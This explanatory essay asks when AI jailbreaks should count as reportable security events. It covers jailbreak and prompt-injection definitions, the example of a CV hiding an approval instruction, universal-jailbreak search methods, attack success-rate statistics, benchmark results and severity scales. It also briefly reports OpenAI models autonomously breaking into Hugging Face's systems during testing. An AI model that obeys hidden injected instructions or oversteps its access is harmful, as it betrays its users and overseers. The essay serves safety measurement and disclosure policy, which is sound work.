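# When a Jailbreak of an AI Model Should Be Reported as a Security Event

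## What a jailbreak is, and what reporting one could mean

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces behaviour they are meant to block. Most of these models are large language models, which write text and computer code in response to written requests and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers try to keep them from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms, and users have looked for ways round those limits since ChatGPT first appeared. For some years a successful jailbreak mostly embarrassed the developer, but the consequences can now be more serious. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, in June 2026 reports of a jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and the company took it offline for almost three weeks. There is still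 no settled view of when someone who knows of a jailbreak should report it, or to whom.

Suppose a school uses a maths tutor built on a language model, and the company behind the tutor has set it up to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil finds a wording that makes the tutor write out the whole answer sheet. This jailbreak bypasses the restriction without breaking into any computer, and the tutor could already solve the problems. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) reports that Microsoft's Mark Russinovich described jailbreaks in similar terms, as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

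*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models withstand known techniques, distinguishes three ideas that news coverage tends to conflate. A hazard is a kind of harm, an attack is the means of inducing it, and risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. With the tutor, the hazard is cheating and the attack is the pupil's wording. The risk depends on how many pupils learn the trick and how much the homework counts. The same attack can induce many kinds of harm, so we can infer very little about the risk just from knowing that an attack exists.

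### Problems that resemble a jailbreak

The attack most similar to a jailbreak is prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that a model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. The recruiter did nothing wrong and may never find out about the hidden text.

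Sources define "jailbreak" differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, and classes instructions planted in outside material separately, as indirect prompt injection. Microsoft (2024) counts both as jailbreaks and divides them by who carries them out. Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that they are different issues and that confusing them does harm, because developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing conclude that it is not their problem. NIST's and Willison's narrower usage suits a discussion of reporting better, because the user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker and any victims are somewhere else. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, often because the model has sent private data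 to a stranger, and that user has an obvious claim to be told.

Jailbreaking also differs from theft, in which an attacker takes private data that a system holds or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. NIST classifies both kinds of theft as privacy compromise, and jailbreaks as what it calls misuse enablement. Someone who has the weights may not need a jailbreak, because further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse. Russinovich said that Skeleton Key, a jailbreak Microsoft publicised in 2024, gave no access to other users' data and no control of the system. The distinction between jailbreaking and theft is clear for a chatbot that only produces text, but less clear once a company connects the model to email, files or payment systems. Microsoft lists unauthorised data access among the possible results of a jailbreak.

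Models also do harmful things that nobody has tricked them into. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own safety testing, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so autonomously, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so this was a serious security event without a jailbreak. A much more ordinary failure is a safeguard that does not work. Maple and colleagues got unsafe answers 11.08% of the time when they put plain hazardous requests to eight models, and 18.65% of the time when they applied jailbreak techniques to the same requests. Both figures may be too high, since the automated graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, but a good share of what looks like jailbreaking is still a model answering a question it should have refused.

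### The layers a jailbreak may have to pass

Refusal training is the innermost safeguard. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests in its own replies. Many developers now also surround the model with classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that read the request or the response and block what they classify as harmful. Some classifiers also read the model's internal activity. CNAS says that attackers used to have to fool one machine-learning system and now have to fool several.

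Account controls determine who can reach the model and which safeguards apply. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that at their release in June 2026, the general public got Fable, with strong safeguards, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos, with fewer. A request that would need a jailbreak on one account may therefore be routine on another. The last layer is monitoring, in which the developer reviews past use for signs of misuse. Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can lead the developer to close an account, and it is one of the few ways to learn that a technique is being used outside research.

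A claim that someone has "jailbroken" a model is incomplete until it specifies which of these layers failed. A technique that defeats refusal training on a bare model may fail against the commercial product, where a classifier also protects the model. Even a technique that gets past every layer may obtain nothing dangerous, because of how developers set their classifiers. Anthropic, for example, deliberately blocks many requests that it believes to be benign, as a safety margin around the harmful ones. A user who gets an answer to a request within that margin has bypassed a safeguard but obtained something harmless. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor and expects many of them. The developer has an interest in classifying findings as minor, but some jailbreaks really are minor, and any rule that made every bypass reportable would cover them too.

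### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks a single request or a few closely related ones. The best-known universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", from the first months of ChatGPT. Users could attach the same text to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex, and get an answer.

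The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of harmful request categories. For Anthropic, unblocking one entire class of harmful behaviour is enough. CNAS proposes three levels instead of two, for jailbreaks that work on a single prompt, on many prompts within one domain, or on many prompts across several domains. "Universal" can also refer to the number of models affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, uses it for flaws that affect many systems at once, whereas NIST calls a technique transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. A jailbreak can work for many kinds of harmful request but on only one model, or the reverse. The distinction matters when deciding whom to tell, because a transferable technique also affects companies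 that may never have heard of it.

Developers and outside analysts broadly agree that no model will resist every jailbreak. Anthropic says full robustness is "probably impossible". According to CNAS, this is because a model learns when to refuse from examples, which give it only an approximate boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no finite set can make it correct for every possible wording, and attackers look for the places where it is wrong.

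Test results fit that account, but they also show that defences differ widely. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Computer Weekly reported that the time its testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In January 2026, one of Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, although testers found narrow ones. AISI then developed a stronger automated attack, and in April it needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. FAR.AI, a research group that tests safeguards, compared four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break.

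Any model is likely to have some jailbreak, so we learn little from hearing that one exists. It is much more informative to know how broadly the jailbreak works, how much effort it takes, and what it lets users get the model to do.

### Vulnerability, exploit, incident and near miss

Security engineers have older terms for this. For example, an online shop's search box may have a fault that lets the shop's database treat what a visitor types as a command. Engineers call this SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. David C notes that it can let an attacker copy or alter an entire database.

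The fault in the search box is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit, and it has existed since the programmer wrote the code. Text that returns the customer list when typed into the box is an exploit, a working means of using the weakness. A tester could keep it on a laptop for years without harming anyone. If a thief uses it to take the customers' details, the shop has had an incident. If another control cuts the connection before any data leaves, the shop has had a near miss, a real attempt that caused no harm because of a second defence or good luck.

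In AI, the weakness in the safeguards corresponds to the vulnerability, and the jailbreak is closer to the exploit. People use "jailbreak" for both, which causes confusion when a developer announces a fix. The shop can permanently repair its search box by changing how the program passes text to the database. A developer can usually block a particular jailbreak, but the approximate boundary that made it possible remains, so someone may find another way through.

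If a researcher finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer, there is a weakness and a working exploit but no incident. AISI's six-hour result against GPT-5.5 is an example.

Someone posts the second jailbreak on a public forum. There may still be no incident, but anyone can now use the exploit, and the developer no longer controls how much time it has to fix the problem. Public posting also does not guarantee a repair. When FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a publicly available jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

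If a fraudster uses a jailbreak to produce messages that cheat people out of their savings, that is an incident, even if the technique is narrow, clumsy and already well known. If the developer's monitoring catches the fraudster before the messages go out, it is a near miss. Microsoft similarly argues that a jailbreak technique should have no incident severity of its own, because severity depends on the consequences of the whole event.

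Whether a jailbreak counts as an incident depends on how the term is defined. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. By that definition, a bored user who talks a chatbot into swearing has caused an incident, because the user has broken the developer's rules. A definition limited to harm, unauthorised access or misuse would exclude most such cases. A duty to report incidents could therefore cover a handful of events a year or a great many a day, depending on which definition it uses.

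### Four kinds of report

"Reportable" is also ambiguous about who receives the report. At least four different reports are possible, and they differ in who reads them and what they must contain.

A researcher can report a jailbreak to the developer so that the developer can fix it. Such a report needs to include the full technique, the model version, and the product through which the researcher reached the model. Developers accept these reports through bounty schemes and submission forms, but Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know these channels existed, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

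A developer can report a jailbreak to a government. Officials can judge whether the finding threatens anyone, warn likely targets, or test whether other companies' models have the same weakness, but they cannot repair the model. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. CNAS wants a standing government process to receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them, and test them on models across the industry.

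A developer can report a jailbreak to other developers, as Microsoft did with Skeleton Key when it warned the other affected companies before publishing the details. For a transferable jailbreak, this is the most important report to make, but nothing currently ensures that anyone makes it. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so the person who discovers a flaw has to tell each company.

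Finally, anyone can report a jailbreak to the public. They may announce that a model has a weakness, which helps customers choose and puts pressure on the developer, or they may publish the method, which also helps attackers. Maple and colleagues publish overall results for each model but withhold the prompts, templates and code, which authorised reviewers can examine under controlled conditions. They treated every release decision as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result.

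Their position shows that a person can consistently support one kind of report and oppose another. CNAS instead proposes routinely reporting jailbreaks to the government and having it authorise public disclosure. A researcher who distrusts official secrecy might want to notify the developer promptly, publish a summary once the fix is in place, and report nothing to the government. Someone else might want officials to hear about crimes and near misses but not laboratory findings, because they think reports of many minor bypasses would make the few that matter harder to notice.

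Who should be told also depends on the jailbreak. The company behind the maths tutor would find a report from the pupil's teacher useful, but no ministry needs to know. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that also works on five other companies' models, telling only the first developer leaves the other five exposed.

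## Confirming that the jailbreak works

A screenshot of a chatbot giving a forbidden answer is weak evidence of a jailbreak. The answer may be wrong, the model may give it only once in fifty attempts, or the model may give much the same answer when asked plainly. Testers check for these problems by running the jailbreak repeatedly under fixed conditions and measuring its attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of target requests) on which it works. This rate is less precise than it looks, because the tester's choices can change it by tens of percentage points.

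### Fixing the model and the requests

The tester starts by recording the model version, its settings, the product or programming interface used to reach it, and the date. The date matters because developers change safeguards without renaming the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. Two people who test the same jailbreak on different days can therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether it works.

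A model's settings also affect the result. Many models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning generally makes them harder to jailbreak. For this reason, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level in FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, described in the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*.

The tester also has to know which safeguards were switched on. For the safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. A real attacker could use either arrangement, but only testing through the developer's service covers the whole product.

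The tester next chooses the target requests. One request and a few rewordings may be enough to support a claim about a narrow jailbreak, but a claim about a universal jailbreak needs a broad set. Timm and colleagues used 360 requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little or no legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical and openly harmful. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous information overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge. This matters because a model's answer is not evidence of a jailbreak if the request was one it could properly answer.

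It is best to choose the requests before trying the jailbreak on them. A tester who tries 200 requests and reports only the 20 that worked can claim a 100% success rate. Maple and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their MLCommons benchmark by tuning their attacks on about 15 requests that they left out of the results.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

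1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 2% and an attacker tries 100 times, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Thirty-five attempts are enough for a better-than-even chance. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, since one tester could honestly report 2% for this jailbreak and another 87%.

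The formula stops working when attempts are not independent. Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak once on each of 100 requests and gets two harmful answers. Each request may have had a 2% chance of working, so that repeated attempts would eventually unlock any of them. Or two requests may work every time and the other 98 never, in which case an attacker who wants one of the 98 will always fail. The tester can find out which is true only by repeating each request. Attempts also aren't independent if the model's randomness is turned off, because repeating a request then gives nearly the same answer. An attacker's chance of success will be higher than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal, and lower if the developer closes their account after ten attempts.

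Results from a public contest suggest that real attempts are far from independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a November 2026 red-teaming contest in which participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 25 messages would have had about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Many of the others probably gave up early, but skill must have mattered too.

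### Defining and grading success

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates for attacks. The models and settings differed, and researchers do not share a standard definition of success. Some count any answer that is not a refusal, some require a real attempt at the task, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. Suppose the maths tutor from the previous section replies "Of course!" and writes out ten wrong solutions. The pupil has gained nothing, but the company may still want to know that the tutor broke its rule.

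Answers can also be useless to an attacker because they are too vague to act on or repeat what any textbook says. Sometimes the jailbreak distorts the request so much that the model answers a different question. But a model may also begin with an apology and then supply everything the attacker wanted, so the people who labelled answers for Timm and colleagues had instructions to ignore the opening words and judge the substance.

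Tests that produce thousands of answers need an automated grader, usually another language model. Timm and colleagues scored each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it included. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a success. None of the checks established whether the information was correct.

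Even a good grader can mislead when real successes are rare. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed. If the grader correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures, it will be right about 98% of the time. But it will flag 9 successes and about 20 failures, so a tester who counted all 29 or so as successes would report a success rate nearly three times too high.

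Real graders can be worse than this. Timm and colleagues checked theirs against human labels for 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts. In the same example, it would flag about 30 answers, 8 of them real successes. The MLCommons grader missed 16.4% of unsafe answers in a human-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so it would flag about 384 answers, also with 8 real successes. When a test flags only a few dozen answers, someone should read them all.

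A grader that misses successes can also cause a universal jailbreak to go unrecognized. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one area. If their grader missed 23.6% of successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold. In biology the grader missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request might score only 67%. The miss rate cannot have been that high for every attack, because the team found ten universal biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, their counts are probably too low, and they acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than the grader detected.

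A grader can also give different verdicts on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four published attacks on five small and mid-sized open models. When it required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with one attack dropping from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the grader's randomness was turned off, so the grader was causing it. The paper recommends more than five verdicts per answer and at least three separate runs of the attack. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout, which suggests that single-verdict results are safer for comparing attacks than for estimating how often each one works.

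Requiring unanimous verdicts means that some harmful answers will be missed. If a grader correctly recognises a certain harmful answer 95% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, it will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. A rule requiring ten unanimous verdicts would therefore miss that answer about 40% of the time. A majority vote would avoid most of these misses. Turning off the randomness makes a grader's verdicts consistent, but they can still be wrong.

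### Comparing with a plain request and stating the uncertainty

The tester should also send the same requests without the jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies passed the grader. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests, including 7 of the 36 on radiological and nuclear topics, while Claude Fable 5 answered none. Without this comparison, a tester would have credited the jailbreak with answers that Grok gives without it. The tester should send each request as many times without the jailbreak as with it, since a hundred tries with a jailbreak will often do better than a single try without it.

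The plain requests can also help identify which safeguard a jailbreak defeats. Fable 5's service blocked all of them before the model wrote anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service let through all the radiological, nuclear, explosives and cyber requests, and the model itself refused nearly all of them.

Chance can easily skew the results of small tests. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and the plain request in 0 of 20. If the jailbreak made no difference, both successes would still come from the jailbroken attempts about a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. Even 54 successes on 72 requests, exactly FAR.AI's 75% threshold, are compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 84%.

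If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a hundred failures are compatible with a rate of 3%. The Anthropic defence that withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in January 2026 faced about 198,000 attempts. This rule would put the chance that an attempt produced a universal jailbreak below about 1 in 66,000, but that figure is not a reliable measure of the defence's strength, because the testers were learning as they went and their attempts were not independent.

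These ranges account only for chance, and the tester's choice of attack settings can matter more. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine versions of one published attack against a small open model, Mistral-7B. The best version worked on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, but 88% of requests succeeded with at least one version. With another attack, the best of 36 versions worked on 81% of requests and the average was about 16%, but every request succeeded with at least one version. Maple and colleagues want researchers to list every version tried and report the best rate, the average rate and the share of requests that succeeded with at least one version.

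Combining versions of an attack covers more requests partly because it allows more attempts. Three of the nine versions ran for the maximum number of rounds, and they succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their successes had been independent, at least one of them would have succeeded on about 93% of requests. The actual figure was 88%, probably because some requests are harder for every version. The combined figure matters to an attacker, who can try more than one version. Anyone comparing two attacks should check that both had the same number of attempts.

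### Whether the answers are any good

There used to be a good reason to discount many jailbreaks. In 2024 Alexandra Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. Maple and colleagues summarise the argument as being that yes-or-no grading overstates attacks that avoid a refusal but obtain little useful information. *The jailbreak tax*, published in 2025 by Kristina Nikolić and colleagues, describes a related problem, which is that the elaborate prompts that get past safeguards can also make a model worse at the task the attacker wants done.

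That loss has become much smaller in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five of the company's Claude models. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. Each question had a known right answer, so they could compare a model's scores with and without a jailbreak and did not need a grader to judge harm. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

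Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort. This is partly because weaker models often failed to decode disguised requests and so never reached the question. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, they averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

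The most worrying result came from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced those models' performance by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues looked for a trade-off between getting past the classifiers and preserving the model's abilities, and found none. They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

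That conclusion seems right for question-answering. It is less certain for long tasks, where small errors can build up over many steps. In a preliminary experiment on one such task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost about 40% of its performance under a selection of the jailbreaks. Multiple-choice questions are also only a proxy for help with a real weapon, and the study covered a single company's models.

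A researcher can borrow the method without producing anything dangerous by giving the jailbroken model difficult but harmless questions from the same field and checking its answers. A good score would make it hard for the developer to dismiss the output as nonsense, but it would not prove that the jailbreak gives an attacker something new, which severity scales address.

### What a benchmark result can establish

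A benchmark applies the whole procedure to many models. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 requests from an existing safety test on 12 models. They kept the requests that at least two models had answered unsafely, ranked them by how many models had responded safely, and took the top 75 in each of 11 categories of harm. Two reviewers then picked 24 requests from each category, for a total of 264. This process selects requests that most models refuse but some answer, so a jailbreak has refusals it could turn into answers. The selected requests therefore do not represent harmful requests in general.

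The team chose models by number of downloads, with no more than one per company in each of two size classes. They planned to test ten, but two became unavailable, leaving eight open-weight models. Each model received the requests in plain and jailbroken form. The grader gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helped someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale made the answer unsafe, so an answer could be graded unsafe for praising a violent crime without giving practical help. That is reasonable for judging a product, but it means an "unsafe" answer in this benchmark may be of no use to an attacker.

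The main score is a model's rate of unsafe answers with jailbreaks minus its rate without them. It averaged 7.57 percentage points overall and about 21 points among the three smaller models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, they may have misunderstood the altered requests, or the grader may have misunderstood their answers, but we can't tell which from the data.

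The grader's error rates also do not fit the overall results. The grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in the human-labelled sample. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers obtained under attack, but it flagged only 18.65%. The sample must have been harder to grade than the full set, so its error rates cannot be used to correct the headline figures. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise, and grade each model relative to a reference model instead.

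Results from different benchmarks, or from different versions of the same benchmark, are even harder to compare. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported an average drop of 19.81 points for the 39 text models in version 0.5. The smaller average drop of 7.57 points in version 1.0 does not show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed.

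### Measuring the effort

Three organisations measure the effort of breaking a model in different units: dollars, attempts and hours.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, dropping the failures early to save money, and divided the amount spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Grok 4.5 had 63, at an average of $58 each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18, at $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if one existed, would cost more than $14,000.

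The ranking is more reliable than the prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 to break Grok 4.5 in the cyber area. For the same model and area, Timm and colleagues also calculated a cost of $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, allowing for the many near-copies among those found. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. An expert could do much better than random search. When an experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations by hand, 385 of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The area also matters. The announcement describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, but random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models.

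Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt will succeed. In November 2026 it put this chance at 1.4% for chemical weapons requests and 2.9% for biological ones on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts at 1.4% would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This measure helps estimate how often ordinary misuse will get through. It also helps compare models, since Gray Swan has tested 54 of them this way. But one success may unlock only one answer, so the measure doesn't show how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works reliably.

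The UK institute AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), reported that the time for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The time also varied by subject, with biological misuse taking 5 hours and other harmful content 10 minutes.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's six-hour jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

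The number of hours a jailbreak takes is easy to understand but depends heavily on who is working. A jailbreak that takes a specialist team six hours could take a beginner months, or a few minutes for someone who finds the finished version online. We also can't compare AISI's six hours with the 1,700 hours in Anthropic's January test, because AISI's figure is the time one successful search took, while Anthropic's is a total for testers who never found a universal jailbreak.

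### Why GPT-5.6 Sol both held and broke

These differences explain an apparent contradiction about GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in July 2026. But *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation, says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. Forkast adds that these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

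FAR.AI and AISI tested different things. In FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, each consisting of one message and sometimes a scripted follow-up. They excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they consider more effective against strong defences but too expensive to run across the whole test. They also gave the models no tools or long tasks, whereas AISI's jailbreaks had to keep working through long tasks with tools.

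According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced the attacks that AISI reported and changed the safeguards to mitigate them before release, and FAR.AI tested the released model. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. After this work, the model should be able to resist combinations of publicly known techniques.

The same thing happened with GPT-5.5. AISI jailbroke it in April, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak when they tested it in the week of 29 June. So FAR.AI's result is good evidence that an attacker using widely available methods will struggle against these models, but it is not evidence that a skilled attacker with a few free days will struggle too.

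### What a credible report should contain

Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident cannot be expected to run all these tests. Once the developer has the conversation and the basic details, it can do the rest. A researcher who wants a government or the public to act on a claim needs considerably more:

- the exact model version, product, account type and settings, with the dates and times of the tests;
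- the target requests, how the researcher chose them, and whether that was before or after trying the jailbreak;
- the number of attempts on each request and every version of the jailbreak tried, including the failures;
- the definition of success, who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader disagreed with people who read the same answers;
- the results for the same requests without the jailbreak, using the same grader and the same number of attempts;
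- a range for the success rate as well as a single figure;
- evidence that the answers were correct and useful, or a plain statement that nobody has checked.

The researcher should also keep the unedited prompts and responses, as Maple and colleagues do, so that authorised reviewers can verify the claim. For a narrow jailbreak, the test could consist of one request, tried 50 times with the jailbreak and 50 times without, and two people who read every answer.

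## Rating how serious it is

Two jailbreaks that work on every attempt can still deserve very different responses. One might get a model to explain an attack that security textbooks already cover, while the other gets it to write a new attack on software that hospitals rely on. Developers, researchers and policy analysts have proposed several scales for telling such cases apart. Most borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws.

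### What CVSS measures

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, a specification from FIRST, an association of security teams, sorts the facts about a flaw into groups. Base metrics describe qualities that stay the same over time and across users. Threat metrics change over time, and environmental metrics describe a particular user's systems. Together they produce a score from 0 to 10. If a rater leaves out the threat and environmental metrics, the formula uses the worst-case values for both.

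The base metrics cover how an attacker reaches the system and how much the flaw harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system's data. The faulty search box in the online shop would score high, because anyone on the internet can reach it and it exposes the customer database.

Suppose someone jailbreaks a text-only chatbot and gets it to write ransomware. The attacker has not read anyone else's data or changed anything on the developer's servers, and the service is still running. A rater who applied the three CVSS impact metrics literally would enter "none" for each, giving a base score of 0. CVSS 4.0 lets raters count damage that spreads to other systems, but the ransomware's eventual victims may have no connection to the chatbot.

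CVSS also gives low scores to some threats against AI agents, the systems that use a model to carry out tasks. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined add-on packages of instructions for agents. Packages that exposed data averaged a CVSS score of 1.84, and those with supply-chain problems averaged 2.30, although an AI grader judged both kinds suspicious. The grader could be wrong, but the scores were plausibly low because the danger lay in what the instructions would lead an agent to do, which CVSS cannot represent well.

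Even for ordinary software, a CVSS score is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the base score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. FIRST provides the threat and environmental metrics partly to account for these factors, but many organisations used the base score alone. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set federal repair deadlines.

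### The four axes of CJS

Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), when it put Fable 5 back on sale in July 2026. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

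| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
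| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The capability gain score runs from 0 to 4 and depends on how much one successful jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws in a program and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expert the model was supposed to replace, because someone has to identify the two.

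Raters could place outputs between the extremes using the four-level scale from *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of models' hacking abilities. At the lowest level, the output proves that a bug exists, for example by crashing the program, but turning it into an attack would take major new research. A more serious output gives the attacker something clearly dangerous, such as access to a company's internal network services, but needs more engineering before it does harm. When it is unclear how much work remains, the rater considers how skilled a person would have to be to finish the attack.

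Ease of weaponization is easy to confuse with capability gain, but Anthropic separates them by the kind of expertise involved. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes hours of delicate prompting but produces work an expert hacker would find valuable would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

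The person who finds a jailbreak has the most influence over its discoverability. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle score for techniques that standard red-teaming would find. A difficult technique scores 0 while its finder keeps it confidential and gets the full score once anyone posts it online, so publication alone can make a jailbreak more severe.

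### Turning four scores into a rating

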